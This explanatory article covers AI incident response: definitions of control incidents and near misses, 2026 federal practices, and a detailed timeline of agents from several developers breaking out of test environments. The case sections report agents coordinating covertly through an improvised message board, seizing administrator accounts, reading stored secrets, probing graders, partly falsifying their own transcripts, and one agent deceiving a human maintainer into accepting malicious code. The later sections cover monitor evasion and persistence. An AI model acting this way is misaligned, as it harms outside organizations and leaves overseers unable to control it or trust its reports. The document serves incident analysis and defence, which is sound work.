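# Incident response and fail-safe planning at AI developers, and the role of national security agencies in AI emergencies

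## What an AI incident, a near miss and an emergency are

Incident response means preparing for harmful events, finding and containing them, and repairing the damage. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers what governments and the companies that build advanced models should have ready before a model causes or threatens serious harm, and what each should do once that happens. It includes fail-safe planning, which means designing mechanisms that put a system into a pre-defined safe state when something goes wrong, as a train's air brakes engage when the pressure drops. It also involves national security agencies, which have intelligence, specialist staff and legal powers that companies lack.

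The main companies involved are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They increasingly run these models as agents, which are models with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that take many steps without a person approving each one. An agent can send a message or change a file while working on a task, so a mistake can have effects before anyone has read the output. During 2026, several developers' agents reached outside systems without authorization during training or testing, and US agencies began to write guidance for such events. Since September 2026, US federal documents have used "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would write "AI", so the term appears in the names of some of the documents and offices involved.

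### How cybersecurity teams handle incidents

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. The standard American guide is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its third revision. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), as that revision is titled, defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. A cybersecurity incident, under a definition taken from US statute, is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. A breach of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules also counts, as does an imminent threat of one.

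Handling an incident involves preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and learning. A company prepares by listing its systems, keeping clean backups and deciding who may disconnect what. It detects trouble when, for example, an alarm shows an employee's account copying files at three in the morning. Handlers confirm that the alarm is real, then respond by blocking the account and isolating the affected machine. Stopping an incident from spreading in this way is called containment. They recover by restoring the machine from a backup, and they learn by working out how the intruder got the password and closing that route. Older editions of the guide drew this as a circle of four phases, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that the circle suited a time when incidents were rare and a team could finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months,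 so in their revised model teams apply lessons continuously during the incident.

It is uncertain whether this cycle carries over to AI. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on the question in May 2026, and some warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's report on the workshop concluded that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when teams apply them to AI.

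### The control incident

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that break the limits their operator set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and they serve either to define the task or to keep people in charge of it. An event can be a control incident without affecting anyone outside the company, and the definition doesn't refer to what the agent "intended".

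The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. But a control incident can also involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorization, contacts outsiders without permission, or makes a payment nobody approved.

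"Uninstructed" in this definition means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes actions caused by prompt injections and backdoors. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent carries them out as though they came from its operator. In a backdoored model, someone has deliberately planted behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed because a person chose them. They do not argue the point at length, but presumably they draw the distinction because the incidents require different responses. After a prompt injection, responders have an attacker to trace and an entry route to close. After a control incident, they have to explain why an agent left its task without being directed to, and the remedy may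 be to change its training or the limits placed on it.

The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a security vendor's co-founder, calls the exclusion a blind spot because it leaves out a cause of harm that companies using agents have to worry about. The objection is only partly right, because an attack that takes over an AI system will normally meet the older definition of a cybersecurity incident. However, the victim may not know which kind of incident it has on the first day, when containment matters most. A company that finds somebody else's agent inside its network sees only the intrusion, and it cannot tell whether anyone was steering the agent until the developer has gone through the agent's logs.

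The October definition is also narrower than the categories NIST staff had sketched five months earlier. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harms caused by AI, whether through deliberate misuse or malfunction. The three agencies' definition covers only one part of the second group, agents that break their limits unprompted, but it does not require that harm occur.

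### Four events that need different responses

People use "AI incident" for at least four things: misuse by a user, which is the most familiar; theft of model weights; a control incident; and a loss of control that the developer cannot reverse. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In practice, the four differ in who is directing the harmful act and what the developer can still do about it.

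| Event | Who directs the act | Invented example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a user | A person breaking the developer's rules | A criminal has a model plan an intrusion into a bank | Close the account; restrict the model for others |
| Theft of model weights | An intruder or a dishonest employee | A foreign service copies the weights and runs them on its own machines | Close the route; the stolen copy is out of reach |
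| Control incident | Nobody | An agent testing software places orders with a real supplier | Halt the agent and revoke its credentials |
| Irreversible loss of control | Nobody | Agents keep running on outside machines after every attempt to stop them | Nothing that restores control |

An incident can fit more than one row. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without being told to, that would be a control incident with the consequences of a theft. If nobody could find the copy, the incident might eventually belong in the last row.

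"Loss of control" is the least settled of these terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature, and then defense, aviation and nuclear usage, for a definition that policymakers could apply, and found no consensus. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, uses the phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with consequences that could be catastrophic. A serious control incident might already meet that definition. The 2026 International AI Safety Report set a higher bar, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this second definition and builds its framework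 on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A response plan can help only if control is recoverable, so the impossible cases can be addressed only through prevention.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, offers a more usable test. It argues that control of an operation has failed when the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorized actions in the time available. In its hypothetical example, the operator of a military logistics system finds bad data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through another service until it is too late to cancel them. A failed intervention like this is worse than an unauthorized action alone, but much less severe than a system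 that no one can ever regain control of. The events of 2026 that prompted public talk of losing control were mostly unauthorized actions that people then contained.

### Near misses and emergencies

The October document defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies want developers to examine near misses because these can expose weak controls before anything has gone wrong. Other industries have done this for decades. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the examples of aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking, where the Basel II framework treats them as data for managing risk. AI has no such common practice. The same paper cites work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation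 and Development (OECD), which found that rules and databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident and whether an incident requires actual harm.

An AI emergency, at the other end of the scale, is an incident whose harm is severe, still spreading, or beyond what the developer can contain alone. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, that is an emergency even if the developer closes the account an hour later. A swarm of agents still moving between outside networks is also an emergency, however little damage it has done so far. Emergencies can result from misuse or stolen weights as well as from control incidents. The government becomes involved when the developer cannot contain the harm alone, because some steps, such as seizing a server abroad, are not open to a company.

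The three agencies do not include "emergency" in their list of definitions. They say that the severity of a control incident depends on the actions taken and the impact on internal or external systems, but they ask each organization to draw up its own severity scores and list scoring among the areas for future work. There is therefore no agreed point yet at which a control incident becomes an emergency. A developer and a government agency could look at the same facts and disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

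### Sharing, reporting and responding

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are easy to confuse. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes them by timing, direction and purpose. The Forum is an industry body whose members that month were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

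| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, before anything has happened | After a qualifying event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among developers, researchers and governments | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |

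A developer that tells its competitors about a new way of defeating safeguards is sharing information. When it notifies a regulator that an agent entered a hospital's network, it is reporting, and its engineers' work in the meantime to get the agent out is response.

Problems arise when one mechanism is used for another's purpose. If anything a company mentions in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, its lawyers will tell its engineers to say less, and the forum will stop receiving early warnings. If the reporting duty covers every anomaly, the authority will receive thousands of notices and miss the serious one. A company that must explain the root cause within days will either guess or file late, because finding the cause may take weeks. And a legislature that requires reports may believe it has arranged for a response when the office receiving them lacks the staff or authority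 to act.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and other early signals mainly to voluntary sharing. Its members have an interest in this position, since any wider duty to report would fall on them. The Forum credits a voluntary sharing agreement signed in March 2025 with concrete security improvements, though it describes none of them. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities include model autonomy, but there is no category for an agent that has actually broken its limits. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, published in Eurasia Review, proposes recording near misses in a standard form so that companies and countries can compare them. Each record would include the assignment, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The two proposals are compatible, because a standard form does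 not have to be compulsory and voluntary sharing would be more useful if every company described the same facts.

### Three hard cases

If a user gets around a chatbot's safeguards (a jailbreak) and has it write malware, this is misuse rather than a control incident, because somebody directed the act, whether one regards the user as the operator or as an adversary. Whether it is an incident yet depends on the definition. Under Raunak and Cihon's working definition, misuse counts as an incident only if it causes harm, and nobody has run the malware. The statute that Nelson and colleagues rely on includes violations of acceptable-use policies, which could make the jailbreak an incident immediately, although the phrase normally refers to an organization's rules for its own computers. Raunak and Cihon also list adversarial inputs among attacks on AI, so they could classify the same jailbreak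 as both misuse and an attack on AI. If the malware later hits a company, that company has an ordinary cybersecurity incident in which the AI was what Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, calls a force-multiplier for the attacker.

In a variation on this case, the user asks an agent for malware, and the agent writes it and then, without being asked, tries it out on a stranger's server. In their footnote, the agencies say only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. This leaves open how to classify a series of actions that begins with an instruction but includes an action nobody asked for.

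Incidents are harder still to classify when the instructions were ambiguous. Suppose an operator tells an agent to "find out why the payment service is failing and fix it." The agent has credentials for both a test copy and the live system. It repairs the live one, and customers lose their orders. On one reading, the agent did what it was told, so there was a badly written instruction but no control incident. On the other, every company has an implicit rule against changing live systems without approval, and the agent broke it. The agencies' mention of implicit limits favors the second reading. So does their example of an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, which suggests that an operator's mistake does not by itself rule out a control incident. The Eurasia Review article adds that permission to use a tool does not authorize every use of it.

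Still, the definition has no test for how clear an implicit limit must be, and the operator gets to describe that limit afterwards. That could matter in court. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. An operator could claim the limit was obvious in order to blame the model's developer, or claim the agent did as it was told in order to avoid having had a control incident at all.

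In the last case, a monitor stops an agent one step before harm. The agent is reconciling accounts and prepares a transfer nobody asked for, but the monitor halts it before the money moves. The federal definition depends on whether the agent broke a limit, regardless of harm. If the agent had already entered a payments system that was off limits to it, and the step was significant, the control incident happened at that moment and the monitor contained it. If the monitor stopped the agent at the boundary, it was a near miss. Neither version would count under a regime that requires actual harm.

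It is also unclear how minor an event can be and still count as a near miss. Agents in training may run into a blocked website or a refused command many times a day, and almost any of these could have led to something worse if the barrier had been weaker. How many of them carried a "reasonably foreseeable" risk depends on who is judging and how much they know about the barrier. The agencies leave the criteria to each organization, so one developer can log the halted transfer as an incident while another records it as a routine blocked request. Comparing their incident counts would then be a poor way to judge whose agents behave better.

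## How fast the incidents of 2026 were detected, contained and reported

Developers may count incidents differently, but the control incidents of 2026 left enough dates to compare how quickly people noticed and responded. The first of three intervals, detection time, runs from the event until someone at the organization running the agent recognizes what it has done. Until then, the organization has no reason to contain it. Notification time runs from detection until the organization tells the people affected and the government. Before then, victims who haven't noticed the intrusion themselves won't know to change their passwords or look for damage. Disclosure time runs from notification until the public learns of the event, which may be when other companies running similar agents first think to check their own.

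These intervals are harder to define in practice. An incident may build up over weeks, so its starting date depends on which event is treated as the start. Detection can also be partial. An engineer may see an alert without understanding it, or understand it without telling anyone who could act. Both problems affect the best-documented case.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Most of the timeline comes from the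 technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

The trouble started during training, two months before the break-in. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Others found the note and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. On May 26, agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not permitted. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time.

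A month later, on June 27, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the service. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, it had a rebuilt version running and had reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

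This was a fast and mostly standard response to a cybersecurity incident. But OpenAI treated the service as the problem, and sent agents back to the same kind of work as soon as the service was running again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again eight days before the outage response.

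The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began on July 11. Agents ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, about two days after the first compromise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not know whose agents they were.

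Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.) At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged odd account activity inside OpenAI's research environment. This was a new round of activity, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

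Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Stopping the runs sooner would probably have prevented much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems.

On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. This showed that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

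OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to recognize that it was involved, while Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion within about two days. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in late July that OpenAI seemed not to have known about the breach until Hugging Face described it publicly (CNAS 2026). The August report reflects somewhat better on OpenAI, because OpenAI's own alert started the investigation and the company would presumably have called Hugging Face about the stolen credentials anyway, but that alert came six days after the attack had ended.

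Containment took longer than the public timeline suggests. On July 20, responders blocked the evaluation from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the model itself. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI also delayed other training runs.

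### Which signs should have been enough

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were, and agents in training do many strange things that have no serious consequences. But the late-May observation was easy to recognize as a warning, because the agents were using the internet after OpenAI had denied them access. Under the definition that federal agencies adopted in October, this would be a control incident, or at least a reason to investigate whether it was one.

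The case for acting on June 27 is even stronger. By then, people had investigated a security alert and found supposedly isolated agents communicating. They knew which evaluation was responsible, and pausing it would have delayed some test results. The attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. Even if they had let the run continue, a written report to the security leadership would have given the July 5 responders a reason to look at the agents as well as the service.

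OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system, which checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for. The claim also doesn't cover whether staff would have acted on the alert, and in June a person decided that an alert did not matter.

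OpenAI kept much of the evidence. Rebuilding the package service cleared the message board, but responders had already preserved the old storage. The files they saved from the outside service on July 20 connected the two companies' investigations. A developer that deleted everything the agents left behind might have contained the incident without learning that there was a victim.

But some of the evidence was unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had worked on falsifying their own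 transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different logs, but either way an investigator has to check an agent's transcript against a record the agent could not have altered.

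METR's report, published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's, confirms only part of OpenAI's account. Three researchers spent six days at the company and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, although METR stands by its conclusions and reports no important redactions beyond those it marked. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope. METR could establish a good deal about what the agents did, but it did not check how quickly OpenAI's staff reacted. The security firm CrowdStrike, working with OpenAI's outside counsel, validated key findings for OpenAI. Hugging Face's disclosure supports the dates of the breach, but for the signs missed in May and June, the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account.

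The explanation of the attack also changed in the five weeks between OpenAI's first statement and the August reports. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents seemed to be looking for the benchmark's answers. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed that a correct answer obtained the wrong way would fail. An early notice can be useful even if it gets the cause wrong, since Hugging Face did not need to know what the agents were looking for to replace its credentials.

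### The other incidents

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations. It found these cases, its first, by reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. In three incidents, its model Claude had reached the internet from an outside evaluation partner's environment and entered production systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a live connection. The earliest break-in dated from April, according to the security company Sophos, so it took about three months to come to light. Sophos credits Anthropic for auditing itself and contacting the victims. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the review, which would be a good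 argument for short disclosure times.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran 122 tests on simulated corporate networks between July 25 and July 28. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI stopped the tests and quarantined the machines within about an hour of a security alert.

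That hour excludes the time before the alert, when the agent was already dealing with real people. One of them, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, recognized the code as malicious and warned the maintainer, who rejected the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent argued with him in public through its accounts, and that he began to doubt his conclusion before testing the code himself. He did not know he was arguing with an AI. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4 and has found no resulting harm.

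Other cases involved government services. An Anthropic agent submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department site. An Anthropic agent also sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July, which went undetected until late September. Police may act on a false tip before it is corrected, for example by visiting the wrong house. On June 18, an OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September 10, 84 days later. How to fix that delay depends largely on whether OpenAI spent most of it unaware of the access or deciding what to say about it.

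Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behavior by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari links Meta's case, which involved its Muse Spark model, to weak testing environments and access controls.

The table sets these cases side by side. "Unknown" marks an interval with at least one missing date.

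| Case | Detection time | Notification time | Disclosure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first unsanctioned internet access, May 26 | Days at most for one team; security leadership learned later | Unknown | Unknown; 71 days from the event to the Black Hat talk |
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face, from July 11 | 9 days | Hugging Face: same day; government: unknown | 1 day after telling Hugging Face |
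| The same breach, from Hugging Face's side | About 2 days | Law enforcement: 3 days at most | 3 days at most |
| Anthropic: three organizations, from April | About 3 months for the earliest | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 25–28 | 3 days at most | Unknown | Unknown; about a week from detection |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: false police tip, July | About 2 to 3 months | Unknown | Unknown |
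| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | Unknown | Unknown; 84 days from event to notification | Unknown |
| Meta and Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The gaps are largest for notification, even though this is the interval a developer controls most directly. Notification was quick in at least one case, when OpenAI called Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that reporting in that case was voluntary.

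Detection times range from days to months and seem to depend on whether the agent was monitored while it ran. AISI had an alarm that went off during the tests, while Anthropic had to find its three break-ins in old transcripts. The table probably makes detection look better than it is, because it omits incidents nobody has noticed. CNAS warns that developers may lack the monitoring to catch dangerous behavior by their own models. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

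### Faulty tests or misaligned models

People who agree on these dates still disagree about what went wrong. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, argues that the failures came from faulty testing environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing OpenAI's agents as "rogue". In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she said that people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions (the rules that score a model's behavior in training) on a task the AI "was directed and given access to do."

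Considerable evidence supports this view. Anthropic's agents had internet access because somebody had misconfigured the test, and AISI deliberately gave its agents full internet access. OpenAI set its agents some tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The claim that old standards would have been enough is harder to defend, because OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the vendor had known about. Better isolation would have limited the damage but might not have kept the agents in.

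The other view is that the models were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals or used methods their developers did not want. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, also quoted by Common Dreams, said that "the AI itself was the attacker," rather than a tool an attacker used. OpenAI agrees that its models were misaligned. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task, which a badly configured network does not easily explain.

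Anthropic replayed the AISI incident by restarting the test from a particular point in the transcript and letting different models continue. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Since the models continued from the same situation, the difference has to come largely from the models rather than their environment. The 83 percent is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people in general, because the starting point came from a run that had led to an attack.

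AISI edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express, the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. A clearer warning in the instructions would therefore have been a weak safeguard.

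The dispute is partly about words. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and cheating, and that both behaviors became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. Khlaaf would presumably call that a faulty reward function, while OpenAI calls the result misalignment. But a model that has learned these behaviors carries them into the next environment, so it matters whether people think the fault was limited to the test.

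The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the OpenAI incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce even when people run them competently. The foundation compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet and led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. It welcomes such incidents because they allow preparation for worse ones while doing little harm. This benefit depends on the incidents remaining minor and on companies noticing them.

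In the first few hours, responders should halt the agents, revoke their credentials, save the logs and warn the victims, whichever explanation is right. The decision about when to restart depends on the explanation. If the environment was at fault, the security team can repair it, test the repair and run the same model again. If the model was at fault, responders also have to isolate it, check related models and other runs, and find out what in training produced the behavior, which would require alignment researchers as well as security staff. If such accidents are normal, the developer should expect another one even after both repairs, and should rehearse for it.

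OpenAI tried two of these approaches in July. After the outage, it repaired the package service and restarted evaluations within two days, and agents got back onto the internet almost immediately. After July 20, it rebuilt the environment and also quarantined the model. The first attempt suggests that a developer should not restart after repairing only the environment if it can't yet explain why the agents were breaking their limits. It doesn't prove that the model was the main problem, because a better repair might have held. In its October analysis, AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent agents from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and it also investigates the model's behavior.

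A developer has a commercial reason to blame the environment rather than the model, since it can repair a sandbox in days while retraining a model may take months. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log these incidents systematically and investigate what "motives" lay behind the behavior in the most serious ones and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. In the OpenAI case, outside researchers had the transcripts but no mandate to examine the company's response.

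## What a developer's incident response plan contains

When OpenAI's responders found supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages on June 27, the on-call staff judged that the test could continue. An incident response plan is meant to reduce reliance on a single judgment like this. It sets out in advance which events trigger a response, how to score their severity, who may stop a run, what evidence to keep, whom to call, and what the developer must check before restarting.

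The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 cover all of this. CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments for AI models. They apply especially to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. According to ExecutiveGov, they build on NIST's cybersecurity guide and the government's experience testing frontier models, and members of a NIST consortium group on agent containment gave feedback. MeriTalk describes that group as a forum for organizations that build and test such agents, so the practices probably reflect what developers thought they could manage. They are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

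### Preparing

The developer first builds technical controls, before any agent runs. It gives each agent only the data and tools its task requires and, where possible, runs it on machines that are discarded after one use. It blocks every network destination except those on an approved list, which agents reach through a monitored gateway. It also looks for ways activity could continue after a shutdown, such as a program that relaunches itself. The agencies are most concerned about agents copying model weights or running a model where nobody monitors it, since either could leave a working copy that the developer's stop command does not reach. According to the National Law Review, developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Agents may therefore exploit gaps that no employee has found.

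Second, the developer sets up severity scores, drills and a channel for outsiders to report trouble, and brings in independent auditors. It also writes a risk assessment before each run, or one for several runs, and starts only if senior leadership accepts the risk, so the decision isn't made by the team whose deadline depends on the run.

A simple severity scale, invented here, might have four levels.

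| Level | What has happened | Who must know | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control blocked an agent that tried to cross a limit | The team running the agent, by the next working day | Log it and count repeats |
| 2 | An agent crossed a limit inside the company | The security lead, within 15 minutes | Pause the agent and its copies |
| 3 | An agent reached an outside system, or may have | The head of security and the outside organization | Stop the run and review related ones |
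| 4 | Harm is severe or spreading, or the developer cannot stop it | The chief executive and the government, at once | Stop every use of the model |

The levels depend on what the agent did, because damage is a poor guide to severity early on. OpenAI's agents had caused no known harm outside the company by June 27, but under this scale the security lead would have been alerted to their messages within minutes and the run would have been paused. When responders can't tell which of two levels applies, they should choose the higher one, which they can lower later. The plan should also set a trigger based on the number of blocked attempts. One refused request means little, but ten times the usual number in an hour could mean that the agents or their environment have changed.

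A plan also has to name somebody who can stop a run at any hour. FedScoop's commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which an analyst detects an intruder using a stolen account but does not know who can approve disabling it. The simplest solution for a developer is to let any on-call engineer halt a run alone, but allow only senior leaders to resume it. Continuing a run by mistake may harm people outside the company, which is worse than wasting some expensive computing time on an unnecessary halt. Engineers will still hesitate if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm, so the plan should state that nobody will be punished for one raised in good faith.

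The contact list should include the cloud host, outside evaluators, software vendors and government offices, with phone numbers that someone answers at night. Staff must also be able to quickly find contacts for organizations that aren't on the list. According to TechRadar, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. Those outside parties were not customers or test partners, so their numbers would not already have been on the list. To reach such organizations, the developer needs someone who can trace an unfamiliar server to its owner, and the owner needs a published security contact.

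### Detecting

The third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity. The developer first defines where each agent may go and what it may do, so that alarms can detect departures from those limits. It then monitors the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the machine and the network, because each can reveal different activity. An agent's written reasoning may contain a plan before the agent has acted on it, and a network log can show data leaving the company even if the written reasoning contained no sign of it. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a password that no task requires, so any use of one suggests that an agent has gone somewhere it had no reason to go.

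TechRadar criticizes the list of layers for omitting identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. The services an agent contacts keep their own login records, which the agent does not write. This is a good reason to add them, particularly when the agent's transcript is in doubt. The agencies' document does refer to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov.

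The fourth practice is to test and protect the monitors. Many monitors are language models that read what an agent writes, so the agent's text could mislead them as a prompt injection misleads an agent. The agencies want developers to attack their own monitors, using people and AI systems, and to keep logs where agents can't reach them. A lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor is working. According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policy should also cover failed controls and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering.

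### Responding

Control incidents differ most from ordinary intrusions in the fifth practice, collecting and analyzing evidence. Investigators of an intrusion copy disks and read access logs to learn what a person did, but in a control incident they also need to learn why the model acted as it did, so the model itself is evidence. The agencies ask developers to preserve its weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the environment, network logs, and any actions or tool calls that a control rejected.

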